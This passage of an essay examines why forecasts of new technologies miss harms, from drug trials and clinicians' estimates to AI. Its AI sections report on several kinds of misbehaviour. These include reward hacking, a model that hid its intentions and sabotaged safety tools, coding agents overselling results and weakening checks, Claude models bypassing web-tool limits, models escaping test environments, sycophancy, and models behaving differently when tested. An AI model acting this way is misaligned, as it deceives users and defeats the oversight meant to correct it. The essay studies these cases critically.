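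In these cases the researchers had noticed the harm and recorded it. But the omissions were often less serious than the percentages suggest. Golder and colleagues examined 20 pooled analyses and found that adding unpublished data usually made the estimate of a risk more precise without much changing its direction or statistical significance. Journal articles are also short, so some of the missing events may have been minor ones, such as headaches, left out for lack of space. Phillips and Cornelius describe a more worrying review, in which the full reports that companies send to regulators showed smaller benefits and more frequent adverse events.

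Reporting a harm can hurt the person who reports it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* covers 11 clinicians who faced repercussions after reporting very serious drug reactions. The first articles on these reactions appeared a median of 7.5 years after the drugs were approved, but that delay also includes the time it took to notice the reactions.

Incentives can also discourage people from looking for harms. Bliss and colleagues call some harms "willfully unforeseen" because a proper analysis would have found them, but people chose not to do one. But rival companies, lawyers, campaigners and journalists can gain from exposing a harm, or from exaggerating one. Profit therefore explains a maker's silence better than everyone else's, and it cannot explain why no independent scientist predicted smog.

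### Liking a technology makes it seem safer

People tend to think that useful things are safe and that dangerous things are useless, although a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated a well-known experiment from 2000 on this tendency with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a scale from 1 to 10. They then read short texts that described either the risk or the benefit as high or low, and rated the technologies again.

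Each text described only a technology's risks or only its benefits, but readers' ratings of the other usually changed too. People who read that a technology was very beneficial came to see it as less risky, and people who read that it was risky came to see it as less beneficial. However, reading that its benefits were low did not change how risky it seemed.

The usual explanation, the *affect heuristic*, is that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. Efendic and colleagues point out that their experiment shows the two judgements are linked, but not that feeling causes the link. A participant might instead have reasoned that engineers must by now have made such a useful technology safe. The participants were also members of the public who had read only a few lines, and professional forecasters know much more.

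Expertise does not seem to solve the problem. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies in which researchers asked a total of 13,011 clinicians to estimate the effects of medical care and compared their answers with the best available figures.

| | Most clinicians were right | Most overestimated | Most underestimated |
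|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3 of 28 outcomes (11%) | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Harms | 9 of 69 outcomes (13%) | 3 of 58 (5%) | 20 of 58 (34%) |

The clinicians were about equally bad at estimating benefits and harms, but their mistakes mostly favoured treatment. The unlimited number of possible harms cannot explain this bias, because the researchers asked about specific harms with known frequencies.

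Later surveys have similar findings about benefits but not about harms. In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, most of 542 clinicians overestimated the benefits of common treatments, and those who expected more benefit were more likely to prescribe. But the British family doctors in *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions* overestimated both benefits and harms. The researchers suggest that family doctors hear more about side effects because they see the same patients for years. If so, a forecaster's view of harm depends partly on whether the people affected report back.

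People also tend to be overconfident about their own plans, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The rail planners in Flyvbjerg and Bester's study may be an example, but it is hard to tell, because planners who want a railway built also have a reason to produce hopeful figures. Kahn and Wiener had less to gain from any one forecast on their list, yet they seem to have been overconfident too.

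The affect heuristic also biases people against technologies they dislike. It should lead an opponent of nuclear power to overestimate its risks and overlook its benefits. We should therefore expect enthusiasts to miss harms and critics to raise false alarms. If most technology forecasts come from enthusiasts, the forecasts as a whole will still favour benefits.

### Knowledge in other professions

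Inventors understand the process that produces the benefit, but the harm may occur in a lung, a marsh or a neighbourhood, which other people study. With DDT, those people were wildlife specialists. Bliss and colleagues think the people affected by a new computing technology can often easily see harms that its creators cannot, because the two groups seldom meet. They cite automated hiring systems that repeated sexist and racist practices.

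Andrews argues that the right people have to take part in the discussion while they can still influence how the technology develops. An outsider such as a physiologist can't change much by speaking at a conference after the factories have opened.

Sometimes consulting more experts would not reveal a harm, because no profession has the knowledge to foresee it. According to Bocconi University's essay, many inventions have a "narrow epistemic base", meaning that they work before anyone understands why.

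Discounting outsiders' warnings is sometimes reasonable, since many of the public warnings in Mazur's sample were false. Even a well-meaning company would struggle to decide which warnings to investigate if it received 40 and only two were correct.

### Do the same causes hide benefits?

The calculation would be the same for 40 possible benefits that nobody planned as for 40 possible harms. The bicycle's effect on women's rights, for example, was probably as hard to think of in advance as traffic jams.

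| Cause | Effect on forecasts of harm | Effect on forecasts of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Open list | Hides most harms | Hides unplanned benefits just as well |
| Scale and delay | Hides rare and slow harms, and those that need many users | Hides benefits that need many users, such as those of a telephone network |
| Adaptation | Hides how soon a harm will come | Makes benefits look more lasting than they are |
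| Incentives | Discourage people from looking for harm or reporting it | Encourage people to promise too much |
| Liking the technology | Makes harms seem smaller | Makes benefits seem larger |
| Knowledge in other professions | Keeps some harms from the people who decide | Little effect on the main benefit, which the designers understand |

Scale, adaptation and the open-ended list of possible effects make side effects hard to foresee, whether they are good or bad. Harms seem especially hard to foresee mainly because the one effect designers specify is a benefit. Adaptation can also undermine forecasts of that benefit, as when flies became resistant to the DDT that was supposed to kill them.

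Incentives and liking a technology lead people to predict benefits more often than harms, but don't make the predictions more accurate. This produces a high hit rate for benefits but low precision, as with the engineer's 40 promises about household robots. Railway forecasts and Hoffmann and Del Mar's review fit this account, because in both, experts overestimated benefits they had correctly identified.

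### Twenty computer scientists on their own inventions

Several of these causes appear together in Do and colleagues' interviews with 20 computer science researchers, ten of them professors and ten doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. They worked on subjects from robotics to security. All had built systems as part of their research, and nine had released something to the public.

All 20 researchers said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none routinely did so in advance. Ten said they spent too little time on the question, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had already seen their own work have unintended consequences. They typically reacted afterwards by changing the design, consulting an expert or dropping the project. One released a demonstration of a language program, expecting few people to try it. Users sent it more than a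 million inputs that exposed its faults, and the researcher spent nights repairing it and answering critics.

The researchers gave several reasons for not looking ahead:

- *No method.* They wanted checklists and examples of past mistakes. None had used the existing tools, such as Envisioning Cards, a set of prompts for thinking about a product's effects on society.
- *Pressure to publish.* Considering consequences took time and earned no credit. Grant applications did ask about wider effects, but applicants described them favourably to win the money.
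- *Reliance on ethics boards.* Some assumed that the university board that approves research on human subjects would catch any problem. These boards protect the people who take part in a study, and American rules specifically bar them from considering effects on society.
- *Good intentions.* One said that "researchers like us aren't trying to create something that could be harmful".
- *Distance from use.* Many thought of their work as an early prototype and could not say at what stage it would become necessary to consider harm.

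The lack of a method and the belief in good intentions could both keep researchers from seeing a harm. One researcher, however, knew that a computer vision project had made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

The researchers all agreed that consequences matter, but this is weak evidence, since few people would tell an interviewer from their own field that they do not care. The admission that none of them looked ahead is more credible because it reflects poorly on them. Do and colleagues also counted good outcomes as unintended consequences, so the 18 researchers with such consequences did not necessarily all produce harmful inventions.

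Later writers mostly agree with Do and colleagues. Bliss and colleagues, writing for the Computing Community Consortium, also blame a system that rewards publications and grants, and they see a similar problem in industry, where companies reward programmers for a product's immediate benefits. Andrews argues that failing to anticipate harm may reflect a lack of skill or incentive as much as a moral failing, and that courts and legislatures usually wait for evidence of damage. He finds this unsatisfying, but notes that officials who wait waste less effort on harms that turn out to be trivial. Both papers rely on argument and selected cases and include no new interviews, so they make Do and colleagues' explanation more plausible but don't test it.

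## Have forecasts about AI made the same mistake so far?

The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed rarely asked what harm their inventions might do. Some leading AI developers, by contrast, published warnings about their own technology years before most people had used it. Enough time has passed to check several of those warnings, and some of the promised benefits, against what happened. Nobody can yet check the forecasts that AI will escape human control.

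### Systems that game their instructions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described ways a machine-learning system could do harm that its designers never intended, using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The paper called this a *negative side effect*. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the mess up. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designers' purpose.

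The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising any change and found that the simplest versions fail. A robot that loses reward whenever the room differs from its starting state would also try to stop people from moving things. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

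They also gave a reason to expect unplanned effects to be mostly bad. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. If so, harms would be more common than benefits among side effects, as well as harder to foresee. The argument is convincing for an office but weaker for a whole society, whose existing arrangements may include problems such as 15,000 horses and 16 billion flies.

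Amodei and colleagues correctly expected these problems to matter more as systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less supervision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for two of its Claude models reported tests for reward hacking as a specific risk. That November, its researchers published an experiment, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, in which a model that had learned to game real coding tasks also began to hide its intentions, co-operate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. Amodei and colleagues foresaw the gaming but not that it could lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

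An experiment can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for two kinds of behaviour in 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. *Overselling* means reporting more success than the agent achieved. In one session, the agent reported in its summary that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission. A language model scored each session against a written rubric.

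| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Zhang's organisation, Transluce | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The rows differ so much that no single rate for "AI agents" means much. But if something goes badly wrong in one or two of every hundred sessions, it is a side effect of normal use, like a country's annual toll of car crashes.

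The closest real counterpart to the broken vase came in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a Claude model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, which read in part, "I may have information regarding this case."

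Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier in the year. In those incidents, described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic called that behaviour misaligned but narrow, and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. That is probably true of break-ins, since few users ask for a cyberattack, but Zhang's public sessions suggest that milder versions of the problem do arise in ordinary use.

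Amodei and colleagues described what would go wrong ten years in advance. The warning reached Anthropic, which is now run by Dario Amodei, one of the paper's two lead authors. But nobody estimated how large the problem would be, and Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing only after the incidents.

### Misuse that came later than feared

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in plausible prose, but withheld the full version because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists how the company expected people to use such systems.

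| Expected benefits | Expected harms |
|---|---|
| Writing assistants | Misleading news articles |
| More capable dialogue agents | Impersonation online |
| Translation learned without paired texts | Abusive or faked social media posts |
| Better speech recognition | Spam and phishing |

All four benefits arrived, though language models are only partly responsible for better speech recognition. If anything, the list of benefits was too modest, because it left out programming and mathematics. The listed harms are all misuses. OpenAI also worried about biased output and allowed for applications it could not yet anticipate, but it listed no harm that a satisfied customer might suffer from using a chatbot as intended.

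Many researchers thought the alarm about GPT-2 was overdone. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and saw the secrecy as an attempt to get publicity. MIT Technology Review later found that people still disagreed about whether the secrecy was a smart precaution or a stunt.

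OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while partners studied the risks. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible its text was. The two largest versions scored 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so releasing the largest added little risk of deception. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

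According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI was wrong to expect serious trouble from GPT-2 itself, which was too weak to be much use to a swindler. But it correctly forecast in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and that misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent.

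Fears about AI fakes in elections followed a similar course. In 2018 the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed fake video could tip an election. In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. There were real cases that year, including a robocall in New Hampshire that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. But Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss a lot. However, independent counts of AI content in advertising were also low.

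The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 American campaigns (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In the 2026 campaigns, the group had counted at least 164 such ads by 4 September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By 11 October it had found 220 videos and more than $137 million of spending. The final total for the midterms was $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

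Some of these ads used AI only in place of stock footage, but others were the fakes that people had feared. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave. In more than 70% of the videos, campaigns did not disclose that they had used AI.

Talarico won. Republican groups had paid for 88% of the AI advertising by October, and their party did badly across the country. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the ads failed, although Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The election result is weak evidence of whether the ads worked, because Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. To measure their effect, researchers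 would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

The political scientist Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries that voters may decide they can't tell what is true and stop believing anything. That effect would not show up in who wins. A fake ad is misuse, but this loss of trust would be a side effect, and it could grow even if every fake failed to persuade. So far, forecasters have been right that the fakes would come, though they expected them in American campaigns about two years too early. It is still unproven whether the fakes change results.

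### Flattery, dependence and learning

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI recognised a problem by 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it called the withdrawn update "overly flattering or agreeable".

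OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new measure and other changes weakened the measure that had been limiting flattery.

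An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Once approval counts for more than a third of the score, training switches from favouring the honest answer to favouring the flattering one. Until then, the designers may see each adjustment as a small improvement.

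OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect, since people tend to like compliments. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. This is worse than the early field studies of DDT, which only failed to count slow deaths, because here the harm raised the score that OpenAI was using to measure the benefit.

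Researchers had foreseen the harm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had used almost the same words in a 2021 essay on how training could go wrong. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and traced part of it to the preferences of the people who rate answers. OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk, but the company did not test for it.

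Warnings about emotional dependence are much older. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it, and in 1976 he wrote that even brief use could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In August 2024 OpenAI warned that users might form social relationships with its new voice model and need other people less, though it thought this might help lonely people. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance when the flattering update came out, but the company had not yet made that work part of its launch tests. OpenAI later admitted that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had expected.

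It is less clear how much harm this does. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, but the estimate does not show that the chatbot made them worse off. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with 981 participants, those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it, so the result has the same weakness as Kraut's early findings about the internet, which faded within three years.

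Forecasters first thought AI would threaten learning through cheating. In 2020, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, listed fraudulent academic essays among possible misuses. In January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT appeared, New York City's schools blocked it on their networks, partly out of concern about its effect on learning. They reversed the ban within months.

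The schools had a point, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly, but when they lost access to it they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints rather than answers largely removed the harm. The experiment covered a few lessons in one subject, so it is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. But it clearly shows a self-inflicted side effect, because the same chatbot that improved students' practice results reduced how much they learned.

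### Promises that came late, and promises nobody made

Some famous forecasts of AI's benefits were much too optimistic about timing. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton later said he had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, so software can do one of their tasks very well without replacing them.

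Forecasts about mathematics were wrong in the opposite direction. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would take about 34 years to beat the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard American university contest, and about 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI would score on a set of school competition problems by June 2022. They predicted 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

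| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | None by then |
| Software makes radiologists unnecessary | 2021 to 2026 | More radiologists |
| 50% on the competition problems | Well after 2022 | 2022 |
| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | About 2059 | 2026, mostly on problems that people had posed |

By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. In November mathematicians saw a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, that AI had helped to produce. Most of the experts were wrong by about three decades, even though the survey question also required AI to choose the theorems, which solving a known problem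 does not demonstrate.

These errors resemble those in Albright's study, where forecasts about computing did much better than forecasts about anything physical. Software can check a proof in minutes, but a robotaxi has to cope with roadworks, regulators and pedestrians. But Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts came true on time, while the AI researchers in 2016 were far too cautious.

Economic benefits have followed more slowly than technical ones. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. That increase came from spending on AI rather than from using it. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity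 growth for a decade once firms adopted it widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the total gain over ten years at no more than about 0.7%. Furman's assessment is closer to Acemoglu's forecast so far, but both forecasts still have years to run.

### Does AI fit the historical pattern?

The same four levels of foresight apply to AI as to the car, with as much room for argument over "partly".

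| Harm | Earliest warning found | Said | Heard | Sized | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking and unintended actions | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: tests, then limits on internet access |
| Machine-written spam and fake news | OpenAI, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Too early | Yes: staged release |
| Fakes in elections | Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Too early; effect on votes unknown | Partly |
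| Flattering chatbots | Cotra, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | Only after release |
| Emotional dependence | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, from 2025 |
| Weaker learning | New York schools, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Briefly |

AI's harms were on record earlier and more publicly than those in the older cases. Nobody predicted smog, but every harm in this table has a warning, and several of the warnings came from the companies that went on to build the systems. General Motors, by contrast, did not publish a list of the dangers of leaded petrol. The popular claim that technologists see only the benefits is wrong about AI. In mathematics, they underestimated how capable AI would become.

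The claim is better supported for ordinary use. Before the flattering update, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with malicious users, as had the company's GPT-2 list six years earlier. Deliberate misuse, such as that of Mitchell's "telethugs" in 1994, is easier to imagine. Flattery and dependence affect customers who are pleased with the product, so a company that measures success by customer satisfaction will tend to find these problems late.

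ChatGPT is also only four years old, about as old as leaded petrol was when the 1926 committee found no good grounds for banning it. Harms that take many users or many years to appear, as smog and thin eggshells did, would not be in the table yet, so the lack of a complete miss is only mildly reassuring.

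## What do frontier AI policy documents forecast?

OpenAI's early forecasts and launch tests dealt mostly with misuse. Governments, companies and international panels have since published many more forecasts about AI, and officials and executives use some of them to decide which models to test or hold back. If the popular claim holds for these documents, they should describe benefits in detail and leave out harm from ordinary use. Or each kind of document may cover one side, with national plans describing growth and safety frameworks describing the dangers of weapons.

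Comparing these documents requires a third category of harm, besides misuse and self-inflicted side effects. In a *malfunction*, a model does something that neither its maker nor its user wanted, as when Claude sent a police department a false tip. The comparison also has to separate forecasts from targets. "AI will raise productivity" is a forecast, which events can prove wrong, whereas "The government will buy twenty times more computing power by 2030" is a target, which a government can meet without anyone being better off.

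### National plans

In the statement that opens *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), President Donald Trump writes that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "spark entirely new industries" and change how people live and work. The plan itself is more specific, forecasting that AI will help Americans discover new materials and drugs, find new ways to harness energy, and make advances in mathematics. It gives no date or size for any of these advances, and only those in mathematics have clearly happened.

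The dates are missing partly because the drafters were mainly writing a list of tasks for federal agencies. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations and remarks that the plan "was not an exercise in vague future modelling". The plan set near-term goals that agencies could carry out, so a reviewer can check whether they did, but not whether the promised prosperity came.

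The American plan does deal with harm, though nearly all of it is misuse. Computer Weekly's *US seeks unquestioned AI dominance* describes the plan's proposals for countering weaknesses in AI models and malicious use by "threat actors". The plan also warns that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it tells officials to test models for these abilities.

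The main exception is jobs. America's AI Action Plan says that AI will improve Americans' lives by complementing their work rather than replacing it, in effect a forecast that a much-feared side effect will not happen. Yet it also proposes retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI and asks the Labor Department to set up a research hub to study AI's effect on employment. These proposals are more useful than the forecast because they allow for it being wrong.

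Britain's plan came six months earlier. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at ministers' request. He thought AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its goals, especially economic growth, and he expected better public services and new skilled jobs. The plan has plenty of numbers, but they are mostly targets for what the government should put in:

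- a public computing resource for researchers at least 20 times larger by 2030
- tens of thousands more AI professionals within five years
- at least five valuable public datasets opened to researchers and companies.

The government's announcement cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise British productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. This upper bound assumes that the country fully embraces AI, and the announcement gave no lower bound. Acemoglu's estimate of the American productivity gain over a whole decade is less than half the IMF's upper bound for a single year.

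Clifford argued that spending the money looks better whether AI progress slows or continues. If it slows, Britain will still gain from using today's models and from having better infrastructure and trained people. If it continues, countries with a stake in advanced AI will shape science and work, and the others will have to accept what those countries decide. He called this an asymmetric bet, concluding that the risks of underinvesting "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite".

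Clifford compared spending too little with spending too much. He didn't consider a future in which AI keeps improving, nearly everyone uses it, and the use itself does harm. Including that possibility might not reverse his conclusion, since Britain could suffer the same harm from models built elsewhere. He did mention some side effects, asking the government to reduce the "sustainability and security risks" of data centres, and he supported the state institute that tests models for danger, but he described the harm of falling behind most fully.

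The American plan also treats losing a race as the main danger. A country suffers this harm by *not* adopting the technology, so it isn't misuse, malfunction or a side effect. Forecasts of this kind are common in both plans, and anyone who only counted mentions of "risk" would mistake them for caution.

Readers at the time noticed the emphasis on benefits. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, described a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". In the UK Government's formal response to Clifford, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the American plan for concentrating on "the positive benefits of AI", in a reaction collected by The American Presidency Project.

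*The AI Prosperity Compact*, which G20 ministers published in September 2026, follows the same order. It begins with productivity, competitiveness, scientific progress and growth, then turns to the workforce, where the first effect it names is a rise in demand.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior officers of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document that asks companies for four layers of control:

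1. Controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others.

The harms it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems when nobody meant them to. Mascellino connects this last harm, a malfunction, to incidents in the preceding months in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments. The signatories therefore covered a harm that had just happened to three of them. Mascellino does not mention flattery, dependence, learning or jobs.

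The Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also creates no legal duty, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which somewhat understates the role of the auditors. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

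The US government also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, but it had not published the framework by early September. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. If the framework contains thresholds, outsiders cannot tell what harms they cover.

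### The international scientific report

The countries that attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, commissioned a regular review of the scientific evidence. The latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, led the group, which included more than 100 experts besides the three named authors and had full control over the contents. Advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), one each.

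They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and *systemic risks*, which come from many people using AI at once. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses slightly different labels and grades the evidence. It marks AI-enabled crime, such as scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, as established.

Most of the headline figures concern misuse. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the official announcement, reports that an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a briefing on the report, states that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology have potential for misuse. Both figures are precise, but they measure what AI can do, not how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will cause.

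The experts also found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This affects every document that relies on testing, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass them.

The International AI Safety Report's coverage of systemic risks has changed a good deal since the first full edition, in January 2025. That edition covered six: risks to jobs, the environment, privacy and copyright, a widening gap between countries in AI research, and overdependence on a few companies. The 2026 edition has sections on only two, jobs and human autonomy. The report had narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and data centres' electricity use no longer has its own section. The autonomy section does add two side effects of everyday use that the 2025 edition had not treated as a separate topic, emotional attachment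 to chatbots and the loss of skills through reliance on AI.

The experts considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. That range is honest but gives planners little to go on. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes that the experts made no specific policy recommendations, so their report does not require anyone to watch for anything.

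### Documents with thresholds

The European Union and several companies have published documents that do state when somebody must act. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the makers of the most advanced models, and it names four risks that all of them must assess:

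- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Companies must also look for other risks to society, and an appendix to the Code suggests examples, including risks to public mental health, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The Code therefore covers side effects, but a company has to assess them only if it concludes that its own model poses such a risk, whereas it must always assess the four.

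For each risk, the company sets tiers of danger, including at least one that none of its models has reached. It must then estimate when it will build a model that exceeds its current tier, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Few policy documents require dated forecasts of danger, and this one could eventually produce a record that researchers can score. The record would be about capabilities, though, because the tiers mostly measure what a model can do.

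The Code also requires companies to report serious incidents to EU officials. Serious harm to a person's mental health counts as one and must be reported within 15 days. These reports could reveal some of the damage from emotional dependence, but they would miss a small loss of learning spread over millions of students, because that loss can't be tied to a particular person or date.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracked three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold. In the first category, for example, a model reaches it if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI committed not to release such a model until it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced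 the risk. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development.

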